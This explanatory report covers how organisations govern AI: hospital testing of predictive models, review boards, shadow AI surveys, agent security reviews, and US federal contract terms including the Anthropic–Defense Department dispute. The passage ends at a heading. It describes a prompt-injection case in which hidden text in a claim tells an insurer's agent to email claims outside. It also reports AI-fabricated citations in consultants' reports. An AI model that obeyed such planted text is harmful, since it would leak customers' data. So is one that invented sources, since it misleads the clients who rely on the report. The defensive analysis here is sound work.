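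| Customers of other record vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The overall figures for accuracy and bias rose from 63% and 44% in 2023. But another 15% of hospitals in 2024 did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. The survey also relies on self-reports, so "evaluated" could mean anything from a year-long silent trial to a single spreadsheet analysis.

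Independent hospitals were much less likely to test their predictive AI models than hospitals in a system, which can share one data science team. Money also seems to matter. Hospitals with higher operating margins tested more, according to a study of the 2023 survey covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* points out that poorer hospitals may lack the expert staff and budget to adapt a tool to their own patients. These hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI at all, which limits the harm from untested models but also means that their patients miss any benefits.

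Chang and colleagues also found that 66% of hospitals using predictive AI made a specific AI committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. Three-quarters named more than one accountable person or group, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but each may assume that another has done the testing.

Hospitals have since adopted AI much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in the 2025 survey, which covered 2,203 hospitals, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of all hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The 2024 survey remains the best guide to testing, but its questions covered only predictive models.

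An AI-drafted clinical note is harder to test than a sepsis score. Every sentence may be accurate, but the note may still leave out the patient's penicillin allergy, and no single figure like AUC measures that. A board could have clinicians compare a sample of drafts with recordings of the visits, but this takes far more of their time than testing a sepsis model on old records.

### What technical staff say about review boards

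For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort held interviews between July and September 2023 with 17 people who build, use or evaluate AI. They chose technical staff over executives, who may know a policy without having worked under it.

Eight of the 17 people worked at organisations with a review board. These included all four in healthcare and both at finance companies, but only one of the five in technology. Hospitals and banks already had committees for risk and quality, so adding a board for algorithms was a smaller change for them than for a software company.

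The four healthcare boards differed in what they reviewed and how they made decisions. One reviewed every algorithm and decided by majority vote. Another reviewed documents and required a unanimous vote. A third also reviewed every algorithm but left the decision to its co-chairs. The fourth, made up of clinicians, could not block a tool. It reviewed tools only at their developers' request, so a developer who expected criticism could avoid review by not requesting one.

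Ten interviewees said that fitting internal governance into existing processes helps it succeed, and six said the same of support from senior leaders. If developers already need a security review to release software, the AI review can become part of that step, which makes it harder to forget or avoid than a separate process. Leaders provide staff and money, and can back the board when it delays a popular project.

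Hospitals already have institutional review boards to protect research participants, but none of the interviewees considered these boards sufficient for AI. The boards usually have no authority over tools that a hospital buys for routine care, and they aren't designed to monitor a tool for years after purchase.

Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described money as an obstacle to responsible AI, more than cited any other obstacle. Reviews take up the time of expensive staff and delay products that could earn or save money. One healthcare interviewee said that full approval for a tool in a setting with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. At a finance company, complex approvals took between two weeks and a month.

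The benefits of a review board are much harder to quantify in a budget than its costs. If a board stops a faulty sepsis alert, nobody can count the patients the alert would have harmed. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, but no interviewee could say what number would amount to success. Several feared that governance jobs would be among the first cut in a downturn. Boards could strengthen their case by recording the faults they find before launch, as one healthcare board already did, and estimating what each would have cost.

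These opinions came from a small group. Hadley and colleagues recruited some of them at a conference on fairness in AI, where people are likely to favour this kind of review. The researchers did not measure whether hospitals with boards had safer tools. Two interviewees, from finance and healthcare, also said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive.

### What hospitals ask vendors

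A hospital that buys a model can test it but usually can't rebuild it, so it needs information from the vendor. The most detailed recent advice is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026). The council brings together hospitals, insurers and manufacturers, and its cybersecurity group wrote the guide. One of the project's two leaders works for Censinet, which sells software for vetting healthcare vendors.

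Before contacting any vendor, the hospital should write down the problem it wants to solve and consider whether something simpler would solve it. It then assigns the proposed tool one of four impact levels, such as low for a scheduling assistant or critical for software that controls a ventilator.

A sepsis alert is harder to place because it fits two of the guide's levels. The guide puts decision support at the medium level if clinicians make the final decision, but puts predictive models that influence treatment planning at the high level. A cautious hospital would therefore choose the high level.

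The guide recommends that hospitals find out, among other things:

- what data the vendor trained the model on, and how it checked for bias by race, sex, age and income
- which other companies' models and services the product depends on
- whether the FDA has cleared the product, and what clinical studies support it
- how the vendor detects a decline in performance
- whether the model has failed, shown bias or been through a recall before
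- whether the hospital can try the product in a test environment

These questions address output quality much more directly than the general security questionnaires do. A hospital can also check some of the answers by calling other customers, which the guide recommends.

The contract should prohibit the vendor from training models on patients' data without written consent. It should also require notice of updates, for example 30 days for ordinary ones and 72 hours for security patches, and let the hospital delay or reject them. With 30 days, a hospital could run a new sepsis model silently before switching to it. The guide also recommends at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a vendor withdraws a product.

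A rural hospital probably could not get all these terms, and the guide allows smaller hospitals to use a shorter list of essential questions. This is realistic, but patients in small hospitals need accurate alerts as much as patients in large ones.

Hospitals also have to look for AI they already own. According to the guide, many have discovered that medical devices gained AI through updates, or that their records software switched on new AI features, without anyone reviewing the change. A board that examines only new purchases would miss these tools, as well as the consumer products, such as Copilot Health, that patients use at home.

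### What federal rules require

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. The agency usually bases its review on the manufacturer's evidence about the product's intended use, and it does not test the product on each hospital's patients. The Joint Commission (2025), the largest accreditor of US hospitals, warns that even an approved tool can disrupt a hospital's routines and lead to errors.

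Congress exempted some decision-support software from device review in 2016. Among other conditions, an exempt tool must not analyse medical images and must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and said that software that raises an alarm for sepsis was a device. By then Epic's first sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. In January 2026 the agency loosened its guidance and said it would not enforce the device rules against some tools that give a clinician a single recommendation. Hospitals therefore have to judge more of this software for themselves.

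A different federal rule has required vendors to disclose information about their models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health records, and hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer validated it. The industry calls this information a "model card". Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

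On 26 October 2026, ONC issued a final rule that removes the model card requirement and also drops 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. ONC had proposed dropping 34 criteria, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final version as significantly scaled back. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027.

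According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued in its proposal that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first argument has some merit. A nurse responding to an alert has no time to read about the model's training data, and the rule never required a model to perform well. But the rule had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, so there had been little time to test whether the cards were useful.

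The cards were probably most useful to the review boards. A board could see from a card that a vendor had tested its model only in large teaching hospitals, and then plan a local test. A board can still ask the vendor for the same information, but the vendor may refuse. Small hospitals lose the most from the change, because they have less leverage over vendors and are less likely to do their own tests.

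### The Joint Commission's guidance

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They advised hospitals to set up formal governance, test tools before use, monitor them afterwards and report AI safety incidents confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that the Joint Commission had not made it part of its accreditation requirements. Doing so could eventually give the guidance force, because many hospitals use accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of these may be unable to obtain independent bias tests.

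The Joint Commission has since added a voluntary certificate. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and training and transparency. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey system, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn one.

The Joint Commission's certificate, like an ISO 42001 certificate, covers how an organisation manages AI and does not approve individual products. The Commission could make it more informative by requiring hospitals to publish test results for their highest-risk tools, such as how often a sepsis alert is wrong. Smaller hospitals with similar patients could use the results to decide what to buy and which faults to test for.

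## AI that enters firms without review

A hospital board or a bank committee can review only the AI that someone brings to it. But employees use chatbots on personal accounts, vendors add AI to software the firm already has, contractors use AI to write reports, and staff install agents on their work computers. In each case, a system can be in use before anyone fills in an intake form.

### How many employees use unapproved AI

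Most of the figures on unreviewed AI use come from companies that sell a remedy for it. The most useful recent survey is by Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services. It covered organisations with at least 1,000 workers, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third of employees used AI outside the IT department's control.

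Other surveys give higher figures. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers one by BlackFog, and Janke's *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (2026) describes one by PagerDuty. Microsoft published its own in *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, and Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports one by the news site Cybernews.

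| Survey | What the company sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | Computers and IT services | 6,000 employees in 12 countries | 20% to 33% use AI outside IT's control |
| BlackFog, January 2026 | Protection against data leaks | 2,000 employees in the UK and US | 49% use tools their employer has not sanctioned |
| PagerDuty, June 2026 | Incident-management software | 1,250 office staff outside IT at large companies | 66% have secretly used banned tools |
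| Microsoft, 2025 | Copilot, among other software | Employees in the UK | 71% have used unapproved consumer tools, and 51% do so weekly |
| Cybernews, 2025 | News, with commission on security products | Over 1,000 US employees | 59% use unapproved tools |

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 counts towards Microsoft's 71% but not its 51%. An employer that has never mentioned chatbots has neither approved nor banned them. A reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a half of employees at large firms regularly use AI that nobody has reviewed.

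The largest study is older and less commercial, though the consulting firm KPMG took part with the University of Melbourne. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the study's results from 48,000 people in 2025. Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

A widely quoted MIT study, reported by Fortune (2025), found that 40% of companies had bought official chatbot subscriptions, while employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. The 90% is a share of companies, not of employees.

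All these surveys depend on people admitting to something their employer may punish. Canale and Soulis also cite one vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 software developers' machines, which avoid that problem. About half the machines had at least one MCP server, a small program that connects an AI agent to other tools or data, and some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. Developers adopt such tools earlier than most employees, so the share among other employees is probably lower.

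### Personal accounts at Samsung

In early 2023 several employees of Samsung Electronics gave ChatGPT confidential material. One reportedly uploaded source code while trying to fix a database, and another submitted an entire meeting to get minutes, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023). On 1 May Samsung told its staff that it was banning such programs and that anyone who broke its security policies could be fired. It soon added that the ban was temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

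Three years later Samsung approved outside chatbots for most of the people it had restricted. Kim (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide* that its consumer-devices division made ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude available on 12 June 2026, after a pilot with about 2,500 employees. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) then announced that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea would get ChatGPT and Codex, an agent that writes software.

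The main difference between the approved version and a personal account is that Samsung can decide who has access, apply its own security settings and hold OpenAI to a contract. In 2023 OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into ordinary accounts, but it planned to exclude business subscribers automatically. An engineer who pastes in source code today may therefore get much the same help as in 2023, with far less risk to Samsung.

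The ban could not retrieve what employees had already uploaded, and there are no public figures on how many obeyed it. Samsung launched the new tools while it was still planning detailed policies for different roles, so employees can get even an approved tool before the rules for using it.

### New AI terms and features in approved software

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists AI features inside business platforms among the common sources of shadow AI. These features are hard to spot because the employee is using a product the firm approved. *AI vendors can change their risk profile between reviews* (2026), an article by the compliance-software company Vanta published by KESQ, warns that most oversight programmes never notice when a vendor's risk profile changes.

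In March 2023, for example, the video-meeting company Zoom changed its terms of service to give itself broad rights to use customers' content for machine learning and AI. Few people noticed until 6 August, when the website Stack Diary wrote about the new terms. The next day Zoom added a promise not to train AI on customers' audio, video or chats without their consent. On 11 August it said it would not use this content to train its own or other companies' models at all. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, blamed a failure in the company's internal process.

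A questionnaire Zoom answered in 2021 would not have covered the new terms, and an annual review could have missed them for months. Large customers with negotiated contracts may have had better protection, but everyone else depended on a journalist reading the terms.

A vendor can also add a feature without changing what the firm pays for. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that employees could use Copilot from their personal subscriptions on work documents, even if their employer had not bought it. Copilot could still read only what the employee could. IT administrators could switch the option off, but an administrator who missed the announcement would not have known to. A firm can reduce this risk by having someone check the AI settings in its main software every month.

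### Undeclared AI in a contractor's report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to examine a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report appeared on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. In August Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, told journalists that the report contained fabricated references. The report also quoted a nonexistent passage from a federal court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported. When a journalist contacted the department, a senior official asked Deloitte for an answer the same day.

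The department published a corrected version on 3 October, which included the first disclosure that Deloitte had used generative AI. Deloitte did not confirm that the AI had caused the errors, and the department said the recommendations had not changed. The firm refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22%, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

According to Accounting Times, Deloitte said the department had licensed the AI tool and hosted it on its own cloud. A security review might have approved this arrangement, since the department's data stayed on systems it controlled. But the July report did not include a statement that AI had helped to write it, and somebody had failed to check the references.

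Checking the references would have taken little work. If one reference in ten is false, someone who looks up 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference. A client could require its contractors to declare how they used AI, name the person who checked the sources and repay the full fee if they invent any. A flow-down clause would extend the same duties to subcontractors.

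Deloitte has since faced similar complaints elsewhere. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a C$1.6 million healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. In *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, Brake (2026) reported that a watchdog said in August 2026 it could not investigate Deloitte's use of AI. Brake also found from internal emails that Deloitte had helped to draft the government's response to the story. By October, Western Australia was seeking a refund for an AI-aided report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). In all of these cases the client paid before anyone found the errors and was left to argue about a refund.

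### Agents that employees install

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on the employee's computer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, can read email, manage a calendar, organise files and run commands. It became popular with software developers in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that security experts feared it would leak data, carry out unintended commands or fall under an attacker's control.

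By 8 February the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told employees not to use OpenClaw at work, according to Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*. Kakao said its notice covered the internal network and work devices and was meant to protect the company's information. China's industry ministry urged organisations to check whether their agents were exposed to attack and to require strong authentication, but did not impose a ban, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reported that OpenClaw's use nevertheless continued to grow, but that doesn't show whether anyone at the three companies kept using it.

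In June 2026, four months after Naver refused one agent, Anthropic (2026) announced that Naver had given its entire engineering organisation Claude Code, an agent with some of the same powers, including running commands on a developer's machine. The Korea Times (2026) called it the largest such corporate deployment in Asia. Naver may have trusted Claude Code more because a company supplied it under a contract and with tools for administrators, but neither announcement explains the choice.

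A firm that bans an agent also needs a way to detect it. Canale and Soulis built a free detector for Windows computers and tested it on 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, repeating each test five times. They also tested two simple rules based only on agent-like behaviour, such as holding an internet connection while running commands. Those rules raised false alarms on every harmless program designed to behave like an agent. The new detector avoided these false alarms by also identifying which AI service a program was contacting, and it found every agent in most runs.

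The detector was much weaker against an agent that worked only intermittently, which a single scan caught about a third of the time. With eight hourly scans in a working day, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 96%, provided the scans were independent. An agent that ran once for ten minutes could easily escape. The researchers tested the detector on only one computer, and it missed agents in a Linux environment that many developers run inside Windows. When the detector finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but does not block the agent, so the firm still has to decide what to do.

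Employees can also connect a personal assistant to work accounts without installing anything on a work computer. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes how such assistants gain access through saved passwords, access keys or a consent screen that the employee clicks through. A scan of company laptops would not find an assistant that runs on someone else's servers, so the firm would have to check which outside applications have access to its email and file systems.

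### What a security review of an agent examines

If the insurer's email assistant became an agent that could update claims and send replies by itself, its reviewers would need to look at five things. Some of the limits they set would hold even if the model did something it shouldn't.

| Area | What the reviewers check | If the model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Does the agent have its own account, separate from any employee's? | Staff can shut off the agent's account without locking out a colleague |
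| Permissions | Can it change a claim or only read it? | The limit holds if the claims system enforces it |
| Data access | Which files can it open, and where can it send text? | It can't leak a file it can't open, but it may leak the others |
| Logging | Does a separate system record what it does? | Investigators still have a record, but the log prevents nothing |
| Irreversible actions | Must a person approve payments and deletions? | The limit holds if the payment system waits for approval, but not if the agent decides when to ask |

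The most important feature of a limit is whether it sits outside the model. An instruction such as "never reveal another customer's details" works only if the model follows it. A database that refuses the agent's request works even if the model ignores its instructions, unless someone has set the permissions wrongly or an attacker has found another way in. Copilot Cowork has both kinds of safeguard, since it can't exceed the user's permissions but relies partly on instructions to resist attacks.

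A fraudster might send the insurer a claim with hidden text that tells the agent to email the last 50 claims to an outside address. The model may detect the trick most of the time. When it doesn't, the theft still fails if the agent's account can open only the claim it is working on and the mail system lets it write only to the customer's address on file. The fraudster could still trick the agent into approving the fraudulent claim, so a person should approve the payment.

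An agent that an employee installs privately will usually fail this review on identity alone, because it uses the employee's account and permissions. The logs may not show whether the employee or the agent deleted a file. If something goes wrong, the security team may have to suspend the employee's account to stop the agent.

Developers are now trying to make agents easier to approve. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) says that most organisations' IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw by default, and presents a version with isolated workspaces, detailed permissions and records for auditors. According to the software company Hancom, Nvidia's NemoClaw similarly separates the agent from the rest of the computer so that a fault can't spread. Isolation firmly limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't protect an email account that the agent needs for its work. OpenClaw Enterprise also uses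 language models to review what agents do, which is a useful but weaker check because text that fools one model may fool another.

Some actions by AI agents don't need a person's approval. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer who praises an internal agent that finds a software fault, writes the fix and adds it to the company's code. Engineers can usually undo a change like that, so a firm might let an agent make it alone but require a person's approval before the agent deletes customer records.

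Attackers can also exploit AI and other software that a firm chose itself. In October 2026 hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, hijacking one of its AI tools as part of the attack. The same month Anthropic confirmed that a security start-up's AI agents had made a limited intrusion into its business systems through third-party software. An approved tool therefore needs the same limits as an unfamiliar one, and reviewers should ask what an attacker could do with its access.

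### Faster approval or firmer bans

Many people in the industry blame slow approval for shadow AI, and at FinCo it did drive staff back to unapproved tools. The software marketplace G2 interviewed 249 business professionals for a study published in May 2026, and 37% said bureaucratic approvals made AI adoption slow at their organisation. G2 earns money when companies buy software, and it used AI to analyse the transcripts, but the complaint is plausible. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% of employees in BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

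Slow approval can't fully explain why people use unapproved AI tools. Cybernews found that 93% of executives and senior managers used them, though they are the people best placed to get a request approved. In PagerDuty's survey, 72% of office staff believed they understood how to use AI in their job better than the team in charge of AI. Some of them would probably ignore that team's decision even if it came quickly.

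Approved tools don't end unapproved use either. In the study of 48,000 people, 70% of those who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. Some may have had permission to use the public tools, but others probably found their employer's tools worse.

Goyal argues in the opinion article *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (2026) that bans increase the risk. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which a ban leaves a firm with nearly as much risk as before. That result depends on assumptions about how employees behave, so it is weaker evidence than data on what employees did after a real ban.

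How well the ban works depends largely on whether the firm can enforce it. One chief information officer told G2 that his organisation blocks everything not on its approved list. A head of engineering at another company said it had no technical means of blocking anything and relied on policy and education. Even a good block on company laptops doesn't stop someone from photographing a document with their phone and asking a chatbot about it.

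A ban can also burden some employees much more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, for whom AI can make up for tools that are hard to use without sight. Some of those whose employers prohibited AI used it secretly, and one person with authority over other staff had knowingly let colleagues use it when they seemed to do so responsibly. A firm that wants these employees to follow its rules needs an approved tool that gives them the same help.

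Pairing bans with approved tools therefore seems better than using either alone, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Samsung and Naver both eventually offered official tools, but neither has published figures on unapproved use before and after doing so. A ban is easiest to defend for an agent with broad access to a work computer, because the firm controls the computer and one mistake could be serious. For a chatbot that helps to reword a public announcement, approving the tool within two days would probably work better than threatening employees with dismissal.

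A large employer could easily test whether staff use unapproved AI mainly because they lack approved tools. It could give an approved chatbot to half its departments, chosen at random, three months before the rest, and compare how much traffic each half sent to unapproved services. It would also need an anonymous survey, because network logs would miss use on personal phones. If unapproved use was barely lower in the departments with the chatbot, the firm would know that a lack of approved tools was not the main cause.

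## US federal contracts and limits on AI use

Buyers usually negotiate to restrict what an AI system can do. The US federal government does this too, but in 2026 it also tried to remove limits developers had placed on their own models. It publishes its standard contract terms and invites comments on them, so outsiders can follow this bargaining more closely than they could in a private purchase.

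### What the budget office makes agencies demand

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025 to govern how federal agencies buy AI. It covers contracts that agencies open for bids from October 2025, but not national security systems. Agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and must make sure they can move their data to another vendor. For "high-impact" uses, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit, a companion memorandum requires an impact assessment, so the agency needs the vendor's test results and documents.

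M-25-22 also directs agencies to favour AI systems developed and produced in the United States, as Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* explains. Apart from that preference, a careful private buyer might want much the same terms.

OMB's second memorandum, of 11 December 2025, concerns the content of a model's answers. It carries out part of President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Language models that agencies buy must be truthful about facts and admit uncertainty. They must also be neutral, meaning developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see, so a speechwriter can still ask for a one-sided argument.

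Agencies must collect enough information from the vendor to judge whether a model meets these principles. This includes at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Large developers already publish most of this, so meeting the minimum takes them little work and the agency learns little from it.

Truthfulness is easier to test than neutrality because an agency can ask 500 factual questions and count the errors. To test neutrality, it might request 100 pairs of essays, each pair arguing opposite sides of a dispute, and compare their length, tone and accuracy. Reviewers would still disagree about some pairs. They would also disagree about which disputes have two reasonable sides, and the answer could change with the administration.

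### The March 2026 draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, including a large catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause, 552.239-7001, for the AI contracts in that catalogue (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

Under the draft, a contractor would have had 30 days after winning a contract to disclose every AI system it used in the work. It would also have had to disclose whether anyone had modified a system to meet a foreign or commercial compliance framework. The draft did not forbid adjusting a model for the EU AI Act, for example, but a developer that had done so would have had to disclose it.

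Only American AI systems were allowed, and the ban on foreign AI extended to components. A contractor could have broken this rule by using an American chatbot that relied on a small open-source model from France to sort incoming requests.

The government would own everything its staff typed into the system, everything the system produced and any custom work. The contractor could not train models on this data or use it for marketing. Its employees could look at the data only when strictly necessary, and the system would have to log each time they did. At the end of the contract, the contractor would have to delete the data and certify the deletion in writing.

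The clause would override any conflicting commercial terms of the contractor or its suppliers. The contractor was also responsible for making its AI suppliers comply, even if they had signed nothing with the government.

The most disputed part was the licence, which allowed the government to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and did not allow the system to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA added that these terms did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights (the numbers that training produces).

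That qualification matters because a chatbot can refuse a request for several technical reasons. It may have been trained to decline, the vendor may have given it standing instructions to avoid a subject, or a separate filter may block the question before it reaches the model. A contractor could change the instructions and the filter without retraining the model, so the draft would probably have required those changes, but a refusal that came from training could have remained.

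Some of this loosening would have been useful. A government scientist working on anthrax defences may need answers that a developer sensibly withholds from the public. But the same licence would have covered an agency compiling profiles of protesters from their public posts. If the agency had legal authority to do so, the developer could not have relied on its own policy against surveillance.

GSA also proposed a right to test a supplier's live system at any time with its own questions, and to suspend the system's use if it performed badly. Testing of this kind would help a city official interpret a vendor's claim of "90% accuracy". Contractors would have to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. They would also have to report within seven days any change that materially weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use.

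### What changed in June

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, after contractors objected strongly to the first. Its official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August. The table is based on three law firms' comparisons: Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026); Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026); and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*.

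| Subject | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Catalogue contracts for AI capabilities | Any GSA contract where a language model processes government data, except for common commercial products and incidental uses |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract or order, unless it specifies otherwise |
| Refusals | None based on a supplier's discretionary policies | Rule removed |
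| Precedence | Overrides the terms of the contractor and its suppliers | Still overrides the contractor's terms and commercial agreements |
| Country of origin | American AI only, including components | "Maximize" use of models under US control; incidental foreign components allowed if they add no security or foreign-control risk |
| Disclosure of AI used | Within 30 days of award | By a date in the contract, or within 120 days of starting work |
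| Data rights | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; no training on its data | Same, but the contractor keeps its existing material in its original form |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them under one rule | Four supplier roles, each with its own flow-down clause |
| Unbiased AI principles | Contractor makes "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Contractor must ensure compliance |
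| Government's test methods | Secret | Secret unless the government uses the results against the contractor |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for bias | Contractor pays, with no cap | Contractor pays up to a cap, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the fault |
| Changes for a single order | Both sides can agree to revise several parts | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |

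GSA dropped the two provisions that would have loosened models' limits most directly. The new licence covered only the features a developer sells commercially, so the government would normally get the same guardrails as other customers. An agency could still write broader uses into an individual order.

The stricter rule on bias could also discourage guardrails. If a model refuses to discuss immigration because its developer finds the subject too risky, an official could interpret the refusal as political bias, and the contractor could no longer defend itself by saying it had made commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to raise this with their AI suppliers and to keep a record of refusals.

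Under the revision, contractors do not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. This is a sensible compromise, because the government can learn more about a chatbot's accuracy by testing it than by reading its weights.

### Whether the clause is final

The GSA clause is now in force for contractors, but GSA has not completed a formal rule. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing regulations before it writes a permanent rule. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the clause would take effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested.

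Those groups still had many requests after the June revision. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the "unbiased AI" rules and to the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). When the revised clause came out, some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

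The issued clause gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the new model and a right to test it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy this structure. This is good advice, because a buyer given only notice knows when its old model will disappear but not whether the replacement works. A small buyer may not be able to get such a term, and Zava warns readers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

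### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, went much further than GSA to remove a developer's limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

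Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on two uses, which a later court opinion describes as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept, but it refused the day before the deadline. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these details from the opinion.

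The department argued that the law and its own rules already limit what the military may do, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations go ahead. It said it had no interest in illegal surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. A commander who depends on an AI system has good reason to worry that its supplier might object halfway through an operation. Elected officials, unlike Anthropic, also answer to voters for how the military behaves.

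Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. It also argued that surveillance law has not kept up with the technology. Agencies can lawfully buy records of where Americans go and what they read online, and AI could combine these into a detailed profile of almost anyone. The company supported other military uses and offered to keep working with the department under its two restrictions.

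The two sides disagreed more about who should set the limits than about what the department planned to do. Anthropic's bans would have constrained the department very little if existing law already prevents the uses the company feared, but they might have been the only firm limit if the law has gaps. Agreeing to them would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own, which probably helps explain why the department refused to accept a written restriction on things it said it did not want to do.

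OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department around the same time. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it would run the models on its own cloud, keep its safety systems in place and involve its security-cleared staff. A developer can accept broad contract language and still keep some technical control, though outsiders can't easily tell how much.

### The order to stop using Claude

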